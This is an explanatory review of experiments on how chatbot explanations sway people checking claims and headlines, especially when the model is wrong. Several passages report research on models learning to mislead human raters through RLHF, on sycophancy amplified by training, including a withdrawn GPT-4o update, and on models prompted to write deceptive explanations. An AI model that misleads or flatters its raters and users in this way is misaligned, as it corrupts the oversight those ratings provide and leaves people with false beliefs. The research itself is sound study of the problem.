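# Language model explanations in human fact-checking when the model is wrong

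## How experiments on AI-assisted fact-checking are built

In AI-assisted fact-checking, a person uses a language model to help decide whether a statement is true. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to follow a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Someone who doubts a statement can paste it into one and get a judgement and a paragraph of reasons within seconds. Researchers have run experiments on how those reasons affect the reader's own judgement. Many find that the reasons help when the model is right and mislead when it is wrong, though some find no harm, and a few find that people catch more errors.

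In these experiments, a claim is a statement that a participant must judge true or false. The verdict is the model's judgement of the claim, and the explanation is the text in which the model gives reasons for that verdict.

### Why an explanation can be fluent, detailed and wrong

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the model's decision process, from plausible ones, which sound reasonable to people. Researchers disagree about how faithful current models' explanations are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations carry information about its behaviour. Other models predicted that behaviour better after reading them, and for the best models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.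 By contrast, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age and then asked them to explain their guesses. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but in one part of the test it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence, so a reader could not have used the quality of the explanation to judge the quality of the guess.

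The errors have fairly ordinary causes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. When asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT gave a title, year and university, but got the title and year wrong. Some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely in the training text for a model to learn them reliably. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training often fails to fix this because most tests of models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing improves a model's expected score.

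Newer models still make mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall across many fields, answers 68 percent of the questions correctly. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that a wrong answer often has the same tone and fluency as a right one. Readers then have to judge the answer by its content alone, which someone who needed help may be unable to do.

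### The usual experiment

Experimenters start with claims they already know to be true or false, often half of each. They collect the model's verdicts and explanations in advance, then recruit participants, usually online, and randomly assign them to groups that receive different kinds of help. One group judges the claims alone to provide a baseline for accuracy. Another group reads the model's explanations, and others may see only its verdicts or source passages found by a search system, with no commentary from a model. Participants mark each claim true or false, often rate their confidence, and may earn a bonus for correct judgements. In a common variant, they see a question with the model's answer and judge whether the answer is correct.

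The choice of comparison group determines what an experiment measures. Comparing people who read an explanation with people who had no help measures the combined effect of the model's verdict and its reasons. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the comparison must be with people who saw only the verdict.

The choice of participants also matters. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that they could follow but mostly could not solve. They reasoned that participants who could work out the answer would not need the explanation, so the experiment would measure nothing. This is sensible, but it means that the results apply to readers who cannot check the answer themselves.

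In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one kind of help, and the experimenters compare groups. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared five such groups. In a within-subjects design, the same person works under several conditions. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) had 19 undergraduates each judge eight answers to mathematics problems with the model's reasoning and eight without, in mixed order and never the same problem twice. Accuracy was 83.6 percent without the reasoning and 80.9 percent with it, a small difference in a small sample. People differ a good deal in knowledge and in how readily they trust a machine, so between-subjects designs need larger groups. Within-subjects designs need fewer people because each person is compared with themselves, but what participants learn under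 one condition can carry over into the next, a problem between-subjects designs avoid.

Experiments measure overreliance, which is accepting the model's verdict when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) express overreliance as the percentage of the model's mistakes that a person accepts, so someone who accepts eight of ten mistakes has an overreliance of 80 percent. When there are only two possible answers, this figure can overstate reliance, since someone who flips a coin will agree with about half of the mistakes without relying on the model.

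When participants rate how strongly they believe a claim, researchers can also compute discernment, the gap between average belief in true claims and average belief in false ones. If people rate true headlines at 70 out of 100 on average and false ones at 40, their discernment is 30 points. If AI assistance lowers both ratings by ten points, discernment is still 30, so people have become more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

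### A hundred claims

A hypothetical example shows why the overall score is not enough. A model judges 100 claims and gets 80 right. People working alone get 65 percent right, both on the claims the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. A second group reads the model's explanations.

| Correct judgements | Model right (80 claims) | Model wrong (20 claims) | All 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
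| People alone | 52 (65%) | 13 (65%) | 65 |
| People with explanations | 72 (90%) | 5 (25%) | 77 |
| Accepting every verdict | 80 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80 |

Overall accuracy rose by 12 points, but accuracy on the model's 20 mistakes fell from an unaided baseline of 65 percent to 25 percent. The explanations would look like a success if only the overall figure were reported. Overreliance was 75 percent, compared with the 35 percent of mistakes that people alone would have shared with the model by coincidence. The readers also did slightly worse than someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything. Zhu and colleagues make the same point with a model that is right 90 percent of the time, where a person who accepts every verdict scores 90 percent but catches no errors.

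The overall figure also depends on how many mistakes the experimenters chose to include. If the same readers behaved the same way with a model that was right on only 50 of the 100 claims, they would get about 58 right, fewer than people alone. In this example, the explanations raise the total whenever the model is right more than about 62 percent of the time. Palod and colleagues deliberately showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, because a nearly perfect model makes too few mistakes to study. This is a good way to measure how people treat errors, but the total score from such an experiment is weak evidence of whether an accurate model helps people overall. When experimenters report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers, the total can be estimated for a different error rate, but only roughly, because people may grow warier of a model that errs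 often.

### Where the wrong explanations come from

An explanation is wrong if it supports a mistaken verdict, and experimenters obtain wrong explanations in different ways. Some run a model on real questions and keep the answers it gets wrong, as Palod and colleagues did with DeepSeek R1. This method comes closest to what users encounter, although the selection of claims may still make errors more common than in everyday use.

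Other experimenters plant the errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real model, and fixed their accuracy at 80 percent. Planting errors lets experimenters closely control what is wrong and how visible it is, so the result depends heavily on the kind of error they thought of.

Experimenters can also instruct a model to write an explanation that supports a wrong verdict, as Danry and colleagues did with news headlines. Such an explanation is called deceptive, while one that supports the correct verdict is called honest. These experiments help show what a propagandist could do with a model. They are weaker evidence about accidental errors, because a model instructed to persuade may write quite differently from one that has got a fact wrong.

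### Two expectations from before the chatbots

Researchers already disagreed about explanations when the systems they studied mostly classified texts and highlighted words. Some hoped explanations would help people check a verdict, since they could notice bad reasons and reject the advice. Others thought explanations, good or bad, make people more likely to agree.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known support for the pessimistic view. The researchers noticed that in earlier studies with favourable results, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often also raised their accuracy. In one of these studies, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87 percent. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which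 the AI was about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short argument written by one of the researchers for the logic questions.

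Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people scored 89 percent with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88 percent when they also saw its highlighted reasons. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's top choice raised accuracy where the AI was right and lowered it where the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5 percent. Most of those mistakes were easy for people to see, and participants learned after every item whether they had been right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants came to rely on the AI less.

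Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people overrely on AI when checking its answers takes too much effort. Checking an argument about a reading passage takes about as long as answering the question, so the argument saves the reader no time. To vary the effort, they ran five experiments in which a total of 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with an AI's suggestion. The explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in the easy and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the hard maze, which was laborious to solve alone even though the path was easy to follow. Paying a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent also reduced overreliance.

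The two sets of results are compatible, largely because a maze differs from a factual claim. A path through a maze is close to a proof, since anyone who follows it will see whether it crosses a wall. In a paragraph about a historical event, a false sentence may look just like the true ones, so the reader needs knowledge from elsewhere to find it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested the path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), which is closer to a chatbot's prose, and found that overreliance was no lower than with the suggestion alone.

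### When the reader's judgement trains the model

Readers' errors can also feed back into the models. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, described in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. If a convincing wrong explanation misleads the rater, training rewards the wrong answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) study fact-checking partly because unreliable ratings may reward answers that only look good. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) mathematically analyze one such bias, a preference for answers that agree with the user's false belief. When agreeable answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers, further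 training makes them more common.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case in a commercial product. An update to its GPT-4o model used, among other signals, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began to withdraw the update after three days. OpenAI thinks the clicks probably contributed to the change.

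The evidence is less settled on whether ordinary training makes wrong explanations more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that it does in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. In one version of the experiment, they accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65 percent after it. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and described two faults in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The program had cut the stories so short that the model could not have determined the answer in about 87 percent of cases, and the scoring model was never given the story. When they fixed these faults in one version, using a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.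 They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on human ratings creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the size of the reported effect, which is probably due in large part to the bugs.

Zhu and colleagues offer some separate evidence, using other models in place of human raters. They looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the raters had missed when they saw only the answer. When shown the explanation, the raters caught 72 percent of these errors if the answering model had not yet been trained on preferences, and 60 percent if it had.

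## ChatGPT explanations compared with Wikipedia passages

Si and colleagues tested whether reading ChatGPT's explanations helps people check claims as well as searching and reading the results does. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and split them into five groups of 16, each with a different kind of help. Everyone judged 20 claims, half of them true. People who read explanations were about as accurate overall as people who read Wikipedia passages, and they took less than half the time. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanations were right only about a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

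### Claims written to fool people

The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection built through an online game played by Google employees (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021, *Fool Me Twice*). A player received a random Wikipedia page, wrote a true or false statement based on it, and marked the sentences that proved or refuted the statement. Another player then saw two statements and had to find the false one. This player could win up to 120 points, but lost some for every second taken and every piece of evidence they asked to see. If they chose correctly, the writers received the lost points. Otherwise nobody scored, so writers did best with claims that were hard but not impossible to check.

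The game produced 12,968 claims, and players picked the wrong statement about 20 percent of the time. Eisenschlos and colleagues examined fifty claims that both people and their own model got wrong. About a quarter depended on the timing of events. One of these was that animal hunts in the Colosseum continued until the 10th century, but the evidence on Wikipedia supports a date of 523. Another quarter required a step of reasoning, and 22 percent restated a fact in unfamiliar words. The wording of others led searches towards the wrong text.

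Two of the fifty claims had the wrong label, and two more lacked a sentence needed to check them. Some of the other labels are debatable. For example, the claim that the composer Darius Milhaud had a child who was his second cousin is labeled true because he married his cousin, but a cousin's child is usually defined as a first cousin once removed. A few of ChatGPT's apparent mistakes on these claims may therefore be labeling errors.

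Si and colleagues drew 200 claims from the collection, keeping only those that needed at least two sentences from Wikipedia to check. These claims were harder to check than most of what people look up. The setup also favoured the passages, because the search covered only Wikipedia, which had the evidence needed to check every claim. A search of the open web may also turn up pages that repeat the false claim.

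### What each group saw

One group saw only the claims, as a baseline. Another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, with words from the claim highlighted. The paragraphs averaged 188 words each, or nearly 2,000 words for all ten. The ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to reach the answer for 81.5 percent of the claims and none of the needed sentences for 7 percent.

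The explanation group read a short paragraph in which ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave a verdict on the claim and summarized the evidence. The researchers had given ChatGPT the same ten paragraphs that the Wikipedia group read and asked whether the claim was true based on that evidence. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78 percent of the claims. Without the paragraphs, it was right for only 59.5 percent, about the same as the people who worked alone. With them, it was right 80.4 percent of the time when the search had found all the evidence and 67.6 percent when some was missing.

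The remaining two groups read material that might reduce overreliance. One read a two-sided explanation, in which ChatGPT argued side by side that the claim was true and that it was false. The other read the ordinary explanation, which cited the paragraphs it drew on, along with all ten paragraphs.

Participants had no time limit, but the instructions discouraged them from searching the web. After each claim, they rated their confidence and wrote a few words about how they had decided. These comments were some of the most useful data in the experiment.

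### Similar accuracy in less than half the time

People working alone judged 59 percent of the claims correctly, compared with 73 percent for people given Wikipedia passages and 74 percent for people given ChatGPT explanations. Both kinds of help clearly improved accuracy, but the one-point difference between them could easily be chance. Explanation readers were much faster, averaging 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 for passage readers. At those speeds, someone with explanations could check about 59 claims in an hour and get 15 wrong, while someone with passages could check about 24 and get six or seven wrong.

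People who read ChatGPT's explanations would have done slightly better if they had accepted every verdict, since ChatGPT was right 78 percent of the time. Any checking they did lost them about as many right answers as it gained. Those who took longer were also less accurate, with a correlation of −0.54 between time and accuracy, while the other groups showed almost no such link. With 16 people, this may be due to chance, but one possible explanation is that the slower readers second-guessed ChatGPT more, usually on claims where it was right.

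Passages also had a drawback, because reading them apparently made people overconfident. Si and colleagues converted the confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and in the groups with help, average confidence was above 0.6 even when people were wrong. Passage readers were more confident on average than explanation readers, whether their judgements were right or wrong.

### When ChatGPT was wrong

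The table separates the claims ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong for every group, including the people who never saw its verdicts. Si and colleagues do not report overall accuracy for the last two groups, so the figures marked "about" are averages of each group's two results, weighted 78 to 22.

| Help | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
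| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Explanation and passages | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped people more than the Wikipedia passages did when ChatGPT was right, but when it was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people with no help. They made the same mistakes as ChatGPT 65 percent of the time (the overreliance rate), while people working alone happened to make those mistakes 51 percent of the time.

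The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people. Accuracy without help was 12 points lower on these claims, and passage readers' accuracy fell from 79 to 54 percent. The difficulty of the claims therefore explains part of the drop from 87 to 35 percent among people who read ChatGPT's explanations. The fairest way to measure the harm is to compare the groups on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, where explanation readers were 14 points less accurate than people without help and 19 points less accurate than passage readers.

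Both of these numbers are imprecise. Each participant judged 20 claims and the model was wrong on 22 percent of them, so a typical participant saw four or five wrong explanations, and a single judgement moved their score by more than 20 points. Each group made only about 70 judgements on claims the model got wrong. Si and colleagues describe the fall from 49 percent with no help to 35 percent with explanations as significant but report no test for it. A standard two-sided test on their averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.1, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if explanations made no difference. The evidence that explanations are worse than passages when the model is wrong is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.03.

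Individual scores in the explanation group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Scores based on four or five claims would vary by about this much even if every reader had the same 35 percent chance of catching each mistake, so the spread is not good evidence that some people are much more gullible than others. The experiment is too small to show who is most at risk.

People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the wrong ones do not seem to have made them hesitate. When asked how they had decided, many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. They found it convincing even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

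No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people factual questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants agreed with the AI's wrong answers 78 percent of the time when they saw only the answer, and 83 percent when it came with an explanation. If ChatGPT's fact-checks worked in a similar way, much of the harm came from the verdict itself, and the explanation added a little.

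### How readers caught mistakes

When readers of a wrong explanation still judged the claim correctly, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself (40.7 percent of cases, or roughly ten judgements). Most of the other correct judgements came from personal knowledge or guesses.

One of these explanations concerned Charles Evans Hughes, a former chief justice of the United States. The claim was that he had "shuffled off this mortal coil in Massachusetts" and that people had then taken him to New York "to be submerged in soil". The claim is true, and Eisenschlos and colleagues use it as an example of a poetic paraphrase. ChatGPT called it false, but explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx, New York. GPT-3.5 had found the right facts but failed to match them to the claim. One participant noticed: "The explanation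 sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim."

A reader who knows nothing about Hughes can catch this mistake from the explanation alone. If ChatGPT had written that he died in Connecticut, the explanation would have been consistent, and a reader without the Wikipedia passages would have had no reason to doubt it.

Kim and colleagues found the same effect in a larger group. Their wrong explanations were deceptive, because they asked ChatGPT to explain why a wrong answer was correct. Three of the twelve explanations contradicted themselves by accident. In one, ChatGPT answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People answered correctly 30.3 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7 percent when it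 was consistent. Only three questions had contradictions, though, and they may have been easier for other reasons. Contradictions are also a weak safeguard, since people who saw one still accepted the wrong answer about 70 percent of the time.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that both people and models had more trouble spotting a missing step in a chain of reasoning than a contradiction or an invented fact. A reader can see a contradiction in the text but has to work out that a step is missing.

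People also rejected ChatGPT's explanations on 13 percent of the claims it judged correctly. Nearly half of these errors came from personal knowledge or guesses. For example, ChatGPT correctly said it was false that Alcatraz inmates could earn time in a music room through good behaviour, but a participant who had toured the prison thought they remembered this and trusted their memory instead. In a quarter of the cases, readers rejected the explanation because its reasoning was poor, even though its verdict was right.

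### Showing both sides

A two-sided explanation gives the reader no verdict to accept. Readers' accuracy rose from 35 to 56 percent on claims that the ordinary explanation got wrong, but fell from 87 to 73 percent on claims it got right. Both changes are significant. Because ChatGPT was right far more often than it was wrong, overall accuracy was lower with two-sided explanations, at about 69 percent compared with 74 percent for ordinary ones.

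The claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons shows when the method works. The claim was true according to Wikipedia. In the case for it, ChatGPT named the spacecraft as Voyager 2, which flew past in August 1989, and counted 14 moons. In the case against, it cited proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had visited, and argued that 14 moons contradict "more than 13". A careful reader can reject both arguments against the claim without knowing any astronomy, since a proposed mission is not a visit and 14 is more than 13.

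The Wikipedia passages were less convenient in this example. Si and colleagues print an extract from the first passage, which covers how close Voyager 2 came to Neptune and what the mission revealed about the planet's magnetic field. The extract does not give the number of moons or mention whether any other spacecraft had visited, so a reader would have had to look further.

The other claim was about the baseball manager Joe Torre. It correctly stated that he won four World Series championships with the New York Yankees and 2,326 games as a manager, but it ranked him third in Major League Baseball history instead of fifth. ChatGPT wrote that Torre ranks third when it argued for the claim and fifth when it argued against it, and attributed both rankings to Wikipedia. Neither paragraph contains a logical error, so a reader who does not follow baseball can only guess which ranking ChatGPT made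 up, and some participants chose the wrong one.

Readers of two-sided explanations most often commented that they had picked the more convincing side (41.8 percent). In another 26.9 percent of cases, both sides supported the same answer. For example, one false claim mentioned the "only" verified original sled prop from the film *Citizen Kane*. ChatGPT argued for the claim as instructed, but a participant noticed that both paragraphs mentioned more than one sled. Sometimes ChatGPT called a claim true when it had been instructed to refute it.

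These lapses helped readers by showing which side ChatGPT could not defend. But they are a weakness of GPT-3.5, and a model that follows instructions better might argue the false side well enough to remove the clue. Two-sided explanations could therefore become less useful as models improve.

Palod and colleagues tested two-sided explanations with newer models and found a similar trade-off. One group of 25 people read the AI's answer to each exam problem with an explanation arguing that it was correct, and another group of 25 read the answer with arguments for and against it. The two-sided version reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 58.0 to 46.9 percent, but it also reduced acceptance of right answers from 74.0 to 67.7 percent. Because half of the answers were wrong, overall accuracy rose slightly, from 58.3 to 60.4 percent. With about 200 judgements in each group, a two-point difference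 could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which may be true, but their experiment is too small to establish it.

In Si and colleagues' ChatGPT experiment, the two-sided explanation both removed the verdict and added an opposing argument, so either change could have caused the effect. The exam experiment isolated the opposing argument by showing the AI's answer to both groups, and the argument still seems to have made participants more sceptical of both right and wrong answers.

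### Adding the passages to the explanation

The other remedy was to show the explanation and the passages together, so that readers could check one against the other. Readers took 2.7 minutes per claim, which suggests they read both. When ChatGPT was right, their accuracy was 87 percent, the same as with the explanation alone. When ChatGPT was wrong, their accuracy was 43 percent, compared with 35 percent for the explanation alone and 54 percent for the passages alone.

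Si and colleagues write in their introduction that both remedies significantly reduce overreliance, but their results do not support that for the combination. The p-value for the improvement from 35 to 43 percent is 0.15, and it appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double it. In their conclusion, they state that the combination does not help.

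Surprisingly, people still accepted 57 percent of the wrong verdicts with the evidence in front of them. Those who caught a mistake mostly did so by using the passages (63.5 percent of cases), so the evidence helped people who relied on it. Those who missed the mistakes may have read ChatGPT's verdict first and then looked through the passages for support. However, the experiment did not record reading order, and the 11-point gap between this group and the passages group could be due to chance.

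Having more text also led to new kinds of mistakes. One false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. ChatGPT listed the nine tours it had found and correctly concluded that the evidence did not support the claim. A participant who saw both the explanation and the Wikipedia passages wrote that the articles mentioned only a couple of tours, but judged the claim true anyway. Among people in this group who rejected a correct explanation, 38.1 percent had misread the evidence and 28.6 percent had found too little of it.

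Si and colleagues conclude that combining explanations with passages offers no benefit over passages alone, but their data are also compatible with a modest benefit. The group shown both had the highest overall accuracy of the five, about 77 percent. On claims that ChatGPT got right, it led the passages group by eight points, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Groups of 16 were too small to distinguish a small improvement from none. Later experiments have tested this with more people, including *Show me the evidence* (2026), which had 208 participants.

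### How accurate the model has to be

Which kind of help is best depends on how often the model is right. If *a* is the model's accuracy, and people keep behaving as they did in this experiment, the share of claims they judge correctly is:

- with explanations: 87*a* + 35(1 − *a*) = 35 + 52*a*
- with passages: 79*a* + 54(1 − *a*) = 54 + 25*a*
- with two-sided explanations: 73*a* + 56(1 − *a*) = 56 + 17*a*

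People do equally well with explanations and passages when 27*a* = 19, or when the model's accuracy is about 70 percent. Below that, they do better with passages, and above it they do better with explanations. ChatGPT's accuracy was 78 percent, only a little above this threshold, so the two groups finished close together. People do better with explanations than with two-sided explanations when accuracy is above 60 percent, the point where 35*a* = 21. The results of Palod and colleagues give a similar figure for exam problems, about 64 percent.

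The next table applies the same calculation to all five groups and adds a person who accepts every verdict without reading anything.

| Model's accuracy | No help | Passages | Explanation | Two-sided | Explanation and passages | Accepting every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 67% | 61% | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 69% | 66% | 66% | 69% | 60% |
| 70% | 57% | 72% | 71% | 68% | 74% | 70% |
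| 80% | 59% | 74% | 77% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% | 82% | 71% | 83% | 90% |

Two-sided explanations are never the best choice in this range. They beat passages only if the model is right less than 25 percent of the time, and people would then do better to believe the opposite of its answers. But explanations are better than no help whenever the model is right more than 35 percent of the time. The last column gives less reason to hope that explanations help people correct the model. Once its accuracy passes about 73 percent, people who read its explanations do worse than people who accept all its answers.

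If a model is right about 90 of 100 claims, people who read its explanations would judge about 82 of the claims correctly, and people who read Wikipedia passages would judge about 77 correctly. But people who read the explanations would accept six or seven of the model's ten mistakes, while those who read the passages would get four or five of the same claims wrong. Someone checking trivia would reasonably prefer the higher total, but someone checking the dose of a medicine might care more about avoiding the model's mistakes.

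The 70 percent figure is a rough estimate. It depends on a 19-point advantage for passages when ChatGPT was wrong and an 8-point advantage for explanations when it was right, and with groups this small, either could easily be several points off. If the advantage for explanations were 3 points, the figure would be 86 percent, and if it were 13 points, 59 percent. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a comparison in which explanations did worse. People vetting AI-generated answers decided quickly with explanations but relied on them too much, which made them less accurate.

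A more serious problem is that people may catch less than the assumed 35 percent of a better model's mistakes, because those mistakes may be harder to notice. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looked sound. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern for very difficult mathematics, where errors by Claude Sonnet 4 were easier to identify than errors by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

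The checkers in both papers were models, and people may notice different things. But self-contradiction was also the main way people reading ChatGPT's explanations caught its mistakes. If a better model never contradicted itself, and readers missed every mistake they had caught that way, their accuracy on wrong explanations would fall from 35 to about 21 percent. The model would then have to be right about 80 percent of the time, instead of 70, before explanations helped readers more than passages. This is close to a worst case, since some of those readers might have found another reason for doubt. The claims a better model gets wrong may also be harder to check from passages, which would lower the threshold.

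GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models do better on this material. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models without passages on about 13,000 claims, about 80 percent of them from FoolMeTwice. When the question was neutral, GPT-5 Mini was correct about 73 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 81 percent, compared with 59.5 percent for GPT-3.5 on the smaller FoolMeTwice set. Both newer models would probably have scored higher if they had been given the relevant paragraphs.

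The same experiments suggest that the remaining mistakes are not obvious. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two smaller models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, endorsed a false claim that the user's question assumed was true. In many of them, a small factual error early in the model's reasoning led to a coherent and confident conclusion. Models were somewhat more accurate when they reasoned before answering, but they also gave fewer neutral answers, so their wrong answers were more likely to take a definite side.

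## Chatbot fact-checks of news headlines

In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers gave ChatGPT the evidence. News is harder for a model to check because a story may be more recent than its training text. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed Americans political headlines with ChatGPT's assessment underneath. ChatGPT recognized 18 of the 20 false headlines, yet people who read its fact-checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw the headlines alone.

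This result was disappointing after some encouraging earlier work. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2021) tested warnings from a hypothetical system that combined AI with ordinary users' ratings. The warnings made people more discerning about what they would share, and adding an explanation seemed to help a little more. The study predates ChatGPT, and its result is now mainly of historical interest.

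### Forty headlines

DeVerna and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,159 people that matched the US population in age, gender, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 real headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. The false ones came from the fact-checking website Snopes, and the true ones from mainstream outlets such as the *New York Times* and Fox News. Half of the headlines favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. Asking people about accuracy can change what they are willing to share, so about half of the participants said whether they believed each headline and the others said whether they would share it.

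Each half contained four groups of between 241 and 311 people. A control group saw only the headlines. A "forced" group saw ChatGPT's fact-check under every headline, and an "optional" group could click to see it. The fourth group read fact-checks written by people.

The researchers collected ChatGPT's answers in January 2023, when it ran on a version of GPT-3.5. They told it they had seen the headline that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. One false headline reported that Joe Biden had bought the film rights to a new "MAD" movie to annoy Donald Trump. ChatGPT called this highly unlikely because reputable outlets would have reported it if it were true. The story came from a satire site, according to the human fact-check. ChatGPT reached the right verdict by judging the story's plausibility, which works less well for true stories it has not encountered.

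ChatGPT called three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13. It never called a false headline true, but was unsure about two. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that it did worse on the true headlines partly because they were more recent.

The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. They expected ChatGPT's fact-checks to affect discernment. In the control group, people believed true headlines about 39 percentage points more often than false ones, and were willing to share them about 9 points more often. The table shows how each kind of help changed those gaps.

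| Help | Change in belief discernment | Change in sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, forced | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT, optional | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Human fact-checks | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

None of the effects of ChatGPT's fact-checks is statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the forced group's belief runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 0.9, so the fact-checks may have done some harm and are unlikely to have helped much.

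### Why catching false headlines was not enough

A fact-checker can improve discernment by lowering belief in false headlines or by raising belief in true ones. The next table splits the forced group's results by what ChatGPT said about the headline. The changes are DeVerna and colleagues' estimates, adjusted for age and education. The last column weights each change by the share of the 20 true or 20 false headlines it applies to, and reverses the sign for false headlines.

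| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Headlines | Change in belief | Effect on discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| All | 40 | | −4.5 |

ChatGPT's 18 correct warnings did not reduce people's belief in the false headlines. Belief rose slightly, but the rise was significant only after the adjustment, and DeVerna and colleagues leave it out of their main results. The human fact-checks barely changed belief in false headlines either. Perhaps the stories ChatGPT rejected were the ones that sounded absurd, which people had already rejected themselves.

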